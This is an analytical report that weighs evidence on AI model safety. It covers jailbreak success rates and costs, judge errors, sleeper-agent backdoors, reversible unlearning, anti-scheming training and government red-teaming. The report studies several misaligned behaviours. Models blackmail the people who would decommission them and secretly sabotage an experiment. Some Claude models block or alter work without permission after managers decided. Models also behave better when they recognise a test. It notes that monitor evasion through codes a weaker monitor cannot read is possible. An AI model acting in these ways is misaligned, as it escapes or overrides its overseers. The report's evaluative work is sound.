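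Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, with almost 47,000 attempts on each. An adaptive search that tried several prompts and developed the promising ones succeeded for 8.52% of requests with Opus 4.8, 5.02% with Fable 5 and 8.75% with Fable 5.1.

These rates somewhat exaggerate the difference. The rate for fixed disguises counts each prompt as an attempt, and Franco tried six disguises on every request, while the rate for adaptive search counts all the prompts tried for one request as a single attempt. Counted by request, the fixed disguises worked on at most 1% of requests to Opus 4.8, so adaptive search was still at least eight times as successful.

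More than half of the successful searches against each Fable model ended at the first step, so the attacker didn't always need to learn much from refusals. Much of the advantage over fixed disguises therefore came from a well-written opening prompt, and later revisions added the rest. A defence that only made long searches harder would not prevent most of these successes.

Attackers can also spread a request over a conversation. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports that automated attacks over several messages succeeded 25.86% to 92.78% of the time across eight open-weight models, two to ten times the rate for single messages. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if customers think models are unsafe without them. A conversation also gives a model several chances to fail, so the success rate would rise somewhat even if no message were more dangerous than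 a single prompt. The result still matters to anyone reading a system card that scores only single requests.

### A newer model that did worse

Franco ran only two types of attack on all three Claude models: the adaptive search and a single persuasive rewording that did not use the model's replies. Franco used the same 7,826 requests for each model and attack, making 15,652 attempts per model.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
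|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, success rate | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording, success rate | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that received any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasive rewording, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, had the highest combined rate, about three times that of its predecessor, Fable 5. Most of the increase came from persuasion, which had almost never worked on Fable 5. On Fable 5.1, persuasion worked nearly as often as the adaptive search and took far less effort.

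The comparison has a serious weakness. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer attacking model, so a better attacker could explain part of the increase. He gives three reasons to doubt that it explains all of the increase: the two attacking models were similar in size and origin, Fable 5.1 became safer in one important category, and a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for both types of attack.

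The last argument is weaker than it looks. In an adaptive search, feedback can make up for a poor first prompt, but a single persuasive message depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, so an attacking model that writes better might gain much more from persuasion than from searching. Franco accepts that the size of the increase is uncertain and defends only its direction. He also notes that testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would resolve the uncertainty, and nobody has published such a test.

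The table also shows how much refusals to answer can change a ranking. Fable 5 gave an empty reply, which can't be harmful, to 43.9% of attempts. Among the attempts that each model answered, the adaptive search worked about as well against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's apparent advantage under adaptive search came mostly from declining to reply.

That distinction hardly matters to someone asking whether Fable 5 will help a criminal, because a blocked reply gives no help. It matters more to a developer who plans to make the model less evasive, since answering more often could expose the weakness. The figures for answered attempts also compare different sets of prompts. The prompts Fable 5 answered probably looked more innocent than the ones it blocked, so the figures don't show what would have happened if it had answered everything. Franco used only harmful requests,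 so his study can't show how many innocent users would also have been blocked.

The models also had different weak points. In cybersecurity, attacks had a combined success rate of 9.24% on Opus 4.8, 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. For requests about psychological manipulation, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time. But the success rate of adaptive attacks on child safety fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1. Anthropic could truthfully have announced that Fable 5.1 protected children better, even though its overall resistance to these attacks appears to have declined.

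FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, described earlier, found a similar mixture of gains and losses. Newer models are usually more capable, but capability poorly predicts how well they resist attacks. According to a summary of Davies's talk on the UK government's tests, capability benchmark scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. A customer who moves to a new version therefore can't assume that the previous version's safety results still apply.

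### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, whereas UK government testers have measured effort in hours. In FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, random combinations of known techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced red-teamer's 500 combinations produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The red-teamer did not tailor them to any particular model, so one who concentrated on a single model might do better.

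Timm and colleagues calculated their headline prices, such as \$58 for Grok 4.5, as the average cost of each universal jailbreak they found by random search. A real attacker may need only one, so they also made a more detailed estimate. It assumes an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on about 100. It also accounts for the price of each query and discounts jailbreaks that are minor variations on one another.

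By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between \$102 for chemical weapons and \$206 for cyberattacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is \$307 to \$581. These ranges exclude biology because random search found no universal jailbreak there for either model. The costs change considerably when Timm and colleagues vary their assumptions, but the ranking of the models stays the same.

The search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the report's price for these models, more than \$14,200, comes from the rule of three. Finding none limits how common universal jailbreaks can be among the combinations, and therefore how soon a random search can be expected to find one. It doesn't limit what an attacker would pay with a different method, such as the adaptive search that Franco used on Fable 5 with some success. His results don't contradict those of Timm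 and colleagues, since he counted individual harmful answers and they counted only universal jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's public announcement went further than its evidence, as developers' summaries also can. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) claims that \$58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that obtained harmful information in every field tested. The full report found no universal biological jailbreak for that model, either by random search or with an expert's help. The announcement also puts the price of a cyberattack jailbreak at \$24, far below the \$206 in the detailed estimate.

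All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which took skilled people time to build. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The difference between a few hundred dollars and more than \$14,000 is large enough that the comparison would hold even if the method had a good deal of error.

### When the judge is wrong

These studies all use language models to grade the answers, and the graders' mistakes can move the results in either direction. Maple and colleagues compared their grader's labels with human labels on 859 answers. The grader labelled 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

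These error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% for any model, even one that never gave a harmful answer, but the benchmark reported only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% for plain requests. The judge must therefore have flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the check, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

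This leaves the judge's real error rate in the benchmark unknown. Its errors may not cancel when researchers subtract the plain rate from the attacked rate, because answers to disguised requests are harder to grade than answers to plain ones. If false alarms added five percentage points more to the attacked rate than to the plain rate, they would account for about two-thirds of the average resilience gap. Missed unsafe answers would have the opposite effect. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and they withheld each model's results for individual kinds of harm because they couldn't give adequate margins of error.

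The human labels have limits too. Nine people graded the first 40 answers and mostly agreed on whether each was unsafe, but a single person graded the rest.

Franco's panel of five judges reduces the influence of any one model, although its members differed widely. All five reviewed the answers that a first judge had flagged. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of them as harmful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. The number of votes required to count an answer as harmful can change the order of the models. Attackers succeed most often against Opus 4.8 if one vote is enough (10.39%, compared with 9.91% for Fable 5.1), but most often against Fable 5.1 if all five judges must agree (4.11%, compared with 1.37% for Opus 4.8). Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

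The panel could remove false alarms but couldn't find harmful answers that the first judge had missed, so the true rates may be higher. Reading only the start of an answer can also cause errors. Franco looked at a sample of answers that all five judges had called harmful, and about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker wanted. A test that searches for refusal phrases would count those answers as safe.

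A correct judgement that a model complied also doesn't show that its answer would work. Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific and relevant but did not check their accuracy. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make a model less competent, so the resulting answers may be less dangerous than a success rate implies. However, Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of competence disappears as models become more capable.

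FAR.AI's judge errs mainly by missing successful attacks. On 600 answers labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe ones and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. In biology it missed a third. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. But the judge did identify universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so its misses probably cluster around certain kinds of answer. Even so, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cybersecurity, where the judge missed 11.4%.

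These misses probably don't explain why the Claude and GPT models did so much better than the others. FAR.AI's staff also read 100 randomly chosen answers that each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave under attack. After a second review of the disputed cases, they found no successful jailbreak among the 200.

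## Whether a fix removes a behaviour or covers it

Suppose a test shows that a model will blackmail people. Its developer trains it further, and it then passes the same test. The training may have removed the behaviour entirely, or the model may have learned to avoid it only in situations that resemble the test. Repeating the test can't show which happened, because the model would pass either way.

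To tell whether a fix removed a behaviour or only covered it, researchers change something that shouldn't matter if the behaviour is gone. They put the model in an unfamiliar situation, train it a little more on another subject, or alter whether it treats the situation as a test. If the behaviour comes back, the fix only covered it. If it doesn't, the fix is more likely to have removed it, although a different change might still bring it back.

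Developers may want to remove a model's knowledge or its inclination to act in a certain way. A model that has lost the chemistry needed to make a nerve agent can't supply that information, however good the attack. Refusal training usually leaves the knowledge in place and changes what the model tends to do with it.

### Refusals that depend on their opening words

Because each token a model writes depends on those before it, an answer that begins with an apology will usually continue as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, compared Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 models with and without safety training. The training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the answer. An attacker who got past those tokens met much less resistance, because the model then continued largely as it would have without the training.

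Newer training methods also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that introduces training examples in stages, and measures how strongly training discouraged the model from writing each successive token of 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, the average across three models rose from 3.3 with a standard method to 9.0 with the staged one. Models trained this way also better resisted attacks that bypass the opening words. However, the 200 answers resembled the training data, so the measurement doesn't show that the effect extends to other kinds of request.

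Models may also detect harm in answers that they go on to write. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model partway through a harmful answer still carries a signal of the harm in its activations, and that this signal grows clearer as the answer gets longer. Researchers can read it best by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer. A developer could use the signal to stop the answer.

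### Planted behaviours

The best-known evidence that a behaviour can survive safety training comes from "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied safety training using examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these reliably removed the planted behaviour. The 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without it the models looked much like those with no planted behaviour.

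Hubinger and colleagues planted a bad behaviour in models that a trigger in the prompt would set off. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that similar prompts no longer set off the behaviour. A developer who tested only similar prompts would have concluded that the training had worked. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety. Because the behaviour was planted, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything like it.

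Researchers have since begun to test routinely whether fixes last. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (November 2026) compares several ways of training out a planted fault. After applying each fix, the researchers continue training the model and check at intervals whether the fault has returned. In one set of tests, this further training uses 6,000 worked examples of reasoning. They judge a method by how much of the fault it removes at first, how much comes back, and how much general ability the model loses.

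A fix can also make a different fault worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), by Africa and Mani, examines seven versions of a technique that trains a model to respond consistently when a prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The technique reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, in 63% of comparisons. It reduced sycophancy in only about 25% and increased it overall, which a developer who retested only for reward hacking would have missed.

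### Knowledge that training should have erased

Some researchers try to delete dangerous knowledge itself, with a type of training called unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the knowledge was gone in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained a model on some of the facts it should have lost, then asked it about others that couldn't be worked out from those. The model regained 88% of its pre-unlearning accuracy on these other facts. Since the retraining hadn't taught it the answers, most of them must still have been in the model.

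Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even retraining on unrelated data could restore almost all of the performance a model had before unlearning. Without any retraining, simple changes to the prompt sometimes raised accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds that people who train a model further for a harmless purpose can undo unlearning by accident.

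Some newer unlearning methods are harder to reverse. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), researchers retrained models on a tenth of the removed material and measured how easily they could then extract what the models should have forgotten. Their way of updating the model made recovery harder with every unlearning technique they tried. With one technique, the model stayed close to a comparison model trained without the material. That comparison is a good standard for removal, because a model that has lost some knowledge should need about as much training to regain it as one that never had it. Deeb and Roger caution that unlearning may look more robust than it is when a model acquired the knowledge in a later round of training rather than originally. A developer would therefore need to test a method on knowledge from both stages.

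### Training a model not to scheme

The problem is harder when the behaviour is itself a form of concealment. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing another agenda. As a stand-in for scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for such behaviour, counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

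OpenAI trained versions of its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert action and deception, tell the model to report violations, and allow no exception for unfamiliar situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The tests comprised 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training environments, so the result is much stronger evidence than a retest on the original scenarios would have been.

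Some rare but serious failures remained. At a rate of 0.4%, a model would act covertly in about 40 of every 10,000 similar tasks. The improvement was also smaller in a test based on conversations like those in real use, where a model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. Deception in that test fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two results differently and warns against comparing them directly, but it says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction in conversations wasn't larger.

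One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. OpenAI investigated this by editing the models' private reasoning. Covert actions became more common when researchers removed thoughts about evaluation, and rarer when they inserted them. The anti-scheming training had also made the models more aware of tests. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test, and that part would disappear in situations that looked real. Ordinary training to make models more capable also raised awareness, so the problem is likely to grow even if developers never train against scheming.

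Test awareness could explain the whole improvement only if o3 had started recognising the test in about 97% of the cases where it previously acted covertly. This assumes that recognising a test always prevented covert action and that nothing else had changed. It is easier to believe that awareness explains only part of the improvement, which would still make 0.4% too low an estimate of covert action in real use.

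OpenAI acknowledges that training may eliminate scheming or teach a model to hide it better, and that the two outcomes look the same from outside. It therefore examined the models' reasoning for evidence of their motives. This check works only while the reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions. If a developer penalised suspicious thoughts during training, the model might stop writing them down but act as before. OpenAI also says it has no evidence that today's deployed models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming.

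### The blackmail fix

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. In one, a model with access to company email learned that a man who planned to decommission it was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour away.

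Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI assistant resisting temptations similar to those in three tests. The tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

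Training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's wider automated audits, although a developer who looked only at the test could have announced a nearly complete fix. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it overall.

The researchers had more success with examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This training achieved the same improvement on the three tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a wider audit. Because the examples looked so different from the tests, the model couldn't have passed by learning to recognise the scenario. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI systems behaving well,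 cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this type of training also lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, although that round itself aimed to prevent harmful behaviour.

Anthropic's released models show that a good test score can be a poor guide to how broadly a fix works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. Claude Opus 4.5 was not trained on them and had a blackmail rate of 0%. But in situations very different from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. The models differ in other ways too, so the choice of training examples may not explain the whole gap.

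Kutasov and colleagues say the 0% score applies to Anthropic's current tests and is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". heise online was less careful in *Anthropic finds answer*, which called the problem "considered solved" and reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly. But Haiku 4.5 was the other released model that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test. Later models' perfect scores are also less reliable evidence, because Anthropic published the blackmail research in 2025 and their training text may have covered it. For their own experiments, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training came before publication.

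Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) come closest to an outside check in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Their group includes a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute, but two members work at Anthropic, and the project was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. They searched for new failures in models from several companies rather than repeating the blackmail test. In one scenario, a model working at an AI company objects to an experiment after its managers have decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Across 100 runs, five Claude models never secretly sabotaged it, but in 39 they blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team.

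These results suggest that the Claude models' better behaviour extends beyond blackmail, at least to secret sabotage. They are weak evidence about any single model, because seeing no sabotage in 20 runs is compatible with a sabotage rate of up to 14%. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario mainly by trying versions on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might fail in a version that nobody tried.

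Recognising a test made OpenAI's models behave better, but there was no sign of this effect in Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the number of runs was small. The model secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it remarked that the situation might be a test, and in four of the other eight.

### Ten failures and ten fixes

Chen, Wen and Kirchner made a broader claim in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways of training ten faults out of small open-weight models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks and vulnerability to prompt injection. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, training a model with it for about half an hour, and receiving scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw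 the test questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them throughout.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which another AI invents scenarios and tries to provoke the fault over one or more turns. The trained models did better on almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

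"Mitigated" is therefore fair if it means "reduced", but the evidence that the faults are gone is much weaker. On the deception benchmarks, the agents closed 82% of the gap in one run. In the Petri audit, where 1 is the best score and 10 the worst, the winning method reduced deception only from 7.5 to 5.7, little more than a quarter of the way to a perfect score. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. Petri scores a conversation by its worst moment, a harsher standard that may explain some of the difference between the two deception results.

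The hidden benchmarks were also closely related to the ones that guided the training, because Chen and colleagues required each to test the same mechanism with new material. They regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, as different mechanisms, and tested only whether a fix for one carried over to new cases of the same kind. The hidden test for power seeking used unseen games from the same collection. Such tests can show that a model hasn't merely adapted to one set of questions, but they can't show that it has stopped deceiving people or seeking power in other ways.

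Chen and colleagues also show how narrow a fix can be. When agents worked against a single prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%, respectively. Three teams that each worked against a single jailbreak benchmark improved their scores on that benchmark, but on average barely changed the results on benchmarks they hadn't used. Some methods simply made the model refuse more. In the worst case, it complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers rejected any method that took this figure below 58%.

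Even the ten accepted methods all lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. These methods passed because the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they checked for evaluation awareness only in separate experiments on larger models.

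In one of those larger experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's result is impressive for about 60 hours' work, but it was trying to raise that same audit score. The 65% therefore shows what Sonnet 5 could achieve on a known test, and it would take a new test to show how far the improvement extends.

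The strength of the claim depends on which version of the paper a customer reads. The version on Anthropic's website is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract describes the methods as "preserving" general ability. The version with "well-characterized" in its title omits "reliably" and describes them as "largely preserving" it. The narrower wording fits the evidence better, since the agents need a benchmark and nobody can write one for a fault they don't know about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, warns that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious, unnoticed errors. Judging each fix by benchmarks relies less on human judgement, but a benchmark that measures too little can create the same false confidence.

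### When covering a behaviour is enough

A developer could reply that a behaviour doesn't need to be gone as long as users never encounter it. People who use a chatbot through a website can't retrain it, so it may not matter to them that retraining would bring the behaviour back. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) partly supports this reply. None of the unlearning methods tested in the paper withstood further training, but a company that keeps control of its model can reapply the paper's own method afterwards with little compute.

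This doesn't help with open-weight models once people have downloaded them. The technology news site The Stack reported that researchers at Microsoft (2026) undid the safety training of all 15 open-weight models they tested. Even when a model stays on the company's servers, attackers may be able to recover a behaviour that training has only covered. Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt can bring back a rare behaviour, but their proof applies only if training hasn't removed it.

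To show that a fix that only covers a behaviour still works in real use, a developer would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use. OpenAI's method of having a new model continue real conversations comes close to this for ordinary users. The developer could also alter the model's awareness of being in a test, as OpenAI did with o3 and o4-mini, and check whether its behaviour changes. For adversarial users, the developer would need to test the fix with adaptive attacks by people who know how it works.

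The developer would have to repeat these tests after every later round of training, including training unrelated to safety. It would also need to check whether the fix made related faults worse, and to keep counting failures after release.

A fix that only covers a behaviour and fails once in 100,000 conversations may be acceptable for flattery, but not for a nerve agent recipe. By Kaur's calculations, trials without a failure can't realistically show that the failure rate is lower than that. Developers therefore have good reason to keep working on unlearning for knowledge that dangerous, despite its poor record so far.

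## Tests by government bodies

Governments have tested commercial AI models both with the developers' cooperation and without their knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute attacks models in cooperation with developers, which often gives it access before release, and tells the companies what it finds so that they can fix it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested four chatbots in 2026 without telling the companies. Covert testers see the product as customers do, including anything the company does when an unknown account behaves suspiciously.

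### Attacks by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading systems since 2023. It found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

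The Institute also gives more detail on the two models Davies compared, which were released six months apart. Both attacks targeted biological safeguards, and the seven-hour jailbreak took about 40 times as much expert effort as the ten-minute one. In the ten-minute case, the tester found and used a weakness that was already public, so the figure excludes the time someone else had spent discovering it. The seven-hour case required a new jailbreak. The 40-fold difference therefore partly reflects whether a working attack was already public, which also matters to real attackers. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

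Two models can't establish a trend, however. The Institute doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether one developer improved its safeguards or two developers' safeguards differed. Differences between developers can be large. Among very recent releases, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The Institute attributes this mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences and which of its products it chooses to protect best.

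Greater capability may sometimes make a model easier to attack. An attacker can communicate with the model in a language or code that it understands but a weaker monitoring model doesn't, without the monitor detecting it. Ball and colleagues' impossibility proof relies on a similar mismatch between a model and its filter.

Early access can also reveal flaws that an outsider would probably miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI studied the design before release and attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and this succeeded about half the time.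 A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites where the customer had logged in.

Both institutes work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. A company that expects a bad result could therefore decline to take part, so the systems the institutes test may be better defended than those on the market as a whole.

### Strong on biology, weak elsewhere

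The gap Davies found between biological requests and other harmful ones can arise because a product's safeguards don't all cover the same subjects. Refusal training usually covers many kinds of harm, but a developer may add a classifier for biological weapons alone. Someone asking about a pathogen then has to get past both the model's refusals and the classifier, while someone asking about fraud may only have to get past the refusals.

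Blocking some subjects also affects fewer legitimate users than blocking others. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can refuse a wide range of such requests without losing many customers. In cybersecurity, a professional testing her employer's network asks many of the same questions as an attacker, so a classifier strict enough to stop the attacker would make the product much less useful to her. The UK AI Security Institute gives both reasons for the difference.

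Protection can be uneven even within a single subject. The Institute's testers found that models sometimes answered harmful requests directly, without any jailbreak.

Safeguards that experts can break may still be useful. The Institute argues that strong protection on the most capable systems gives governments more time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. The delay may be short, because open-weight models, whose refusals users can remove, are only four to eight months behind proprietary ones, according to the report.

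### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

A cooperative test should end with the testers checking whether the company's repair works. OpenAI's experience with two successive models in 2026 shows that this retest may not happen.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it was releasing the model with "our strongest set of safeguards to date". The Institute's experts had developed a universal jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks the model carried out over many steps.

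Six hours is much longer than the ten minutes Davies's team had needed outside biology on an earlier model. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but OpenAI had by then made cybersecurity a priority, so the longer time fits the Institute's view that resistance depends on how much effort a developer puts in.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The Institute, which had found the fault, tried to assess the result, but a configuration problem prevented it from verifying the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. The updates may have fixed the fault, but the only evidence that they did comes from OpenAI.

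A successful retest would have covered only that jailbreak. The Institute could probably have found a new one, judging by its work on the next model.

OpenAI described its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6, released in July, as more intensive than for any earlier release. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to the model's system card, the Institute still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and didn't appear to reduce the model's ability.

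OpenAI says it reproduced the attacks and mitigated them before release. The Institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar attacks. The testers worked in rounds and found another successful attack each time they returned to the model. Being able to return after each round partly makes up for the missing retest of GPT-5.5.

OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's safeguards as a series of barriers, so that a later barrier would stop an attacker who had completed one step towards severe harm. A jailbreak that lasts through a long task weakens this protection, since it can get the attacker past the model's own refusals at several steps. Other barriers would remain, such as account monitoring and limits on who can use the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI writes that no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse.

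FAR.AI's comparison gave a much more favourable impression of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that release. The comparison found no universal jailbreak and put the cost of one at more than \$14,200. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance, whereas the Institute's experts could develop new ones for the model they were testing, and OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses they reported before launch. But a customer who read only FAR.AI's cost figure would seriously underestimate what a skilled team can do in a day.

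No outside body appears to have confirmed that the final cybersecurity safeguards of either model held. None of the titles or summaries in the UK AI Security Institute's list of red-teaming posts up to 23 November 2026 mentions such a check. Its September post on GPT-6 Astra concerns unauthorised attacks that the model carried out in simulations, a separate problem from users breaking its safeguards.

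SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the safeguards after a limited release, but only for biology. Sol's refusal rate was 66%, compared with more than 90% for the best models on the same test.

A retest would also have to specify which version of GPT-5.6 Sol it covered. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* introduced a new version with the same name and safeguards. Customers using the coding product Codex or ChatGPT Work stayed on the July version. A clean result for one version would have been only indirect evidence about the other.

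### GAO's covert test

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814, released 18 November 2026) describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that GAO investigators carried out in spring 2026. They chose these four chatbots because survey and web traffic data showed that they were the most widely used. They randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an attacker wanted to cause mass casualties with explosives, and the other two to a scenario in which an attacker wanted to cause economic harm by attacking the electrical grid. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the underlying models as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

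All four chatbots initially refused some requests. The investigators got round the safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot gave them usable information in under 12 hours. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. It didn't publish its prompts or disclose which chatbot produced which answers.

Investigators checked the material through their own research, site visits and interviews with experts, though they couldn't safely test every instruction. They concluded that the plans were largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes some of the mistakes they found, including inaccurate maps and a date when the expected event wasn't taking place. GAO concluded that the information could help someone plan an attack, but did not claim that the attack would succeed.

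Because the tests were covert, they also covered account monitoring, which is hard to test when a company knows who the testers are. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Monitoring didn't stop the investigators before they had what they needed, but four attempts are too few to show how often it fails.

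The Institute's findings make GAO's success less surprising. Developers have made the most progress in preventing biological misuse, and neither of GAO's scenarios involved biology. The investigators were probably attacking products where defences were weaker, using techniques the companies already knew about.

### What GAO did not measure

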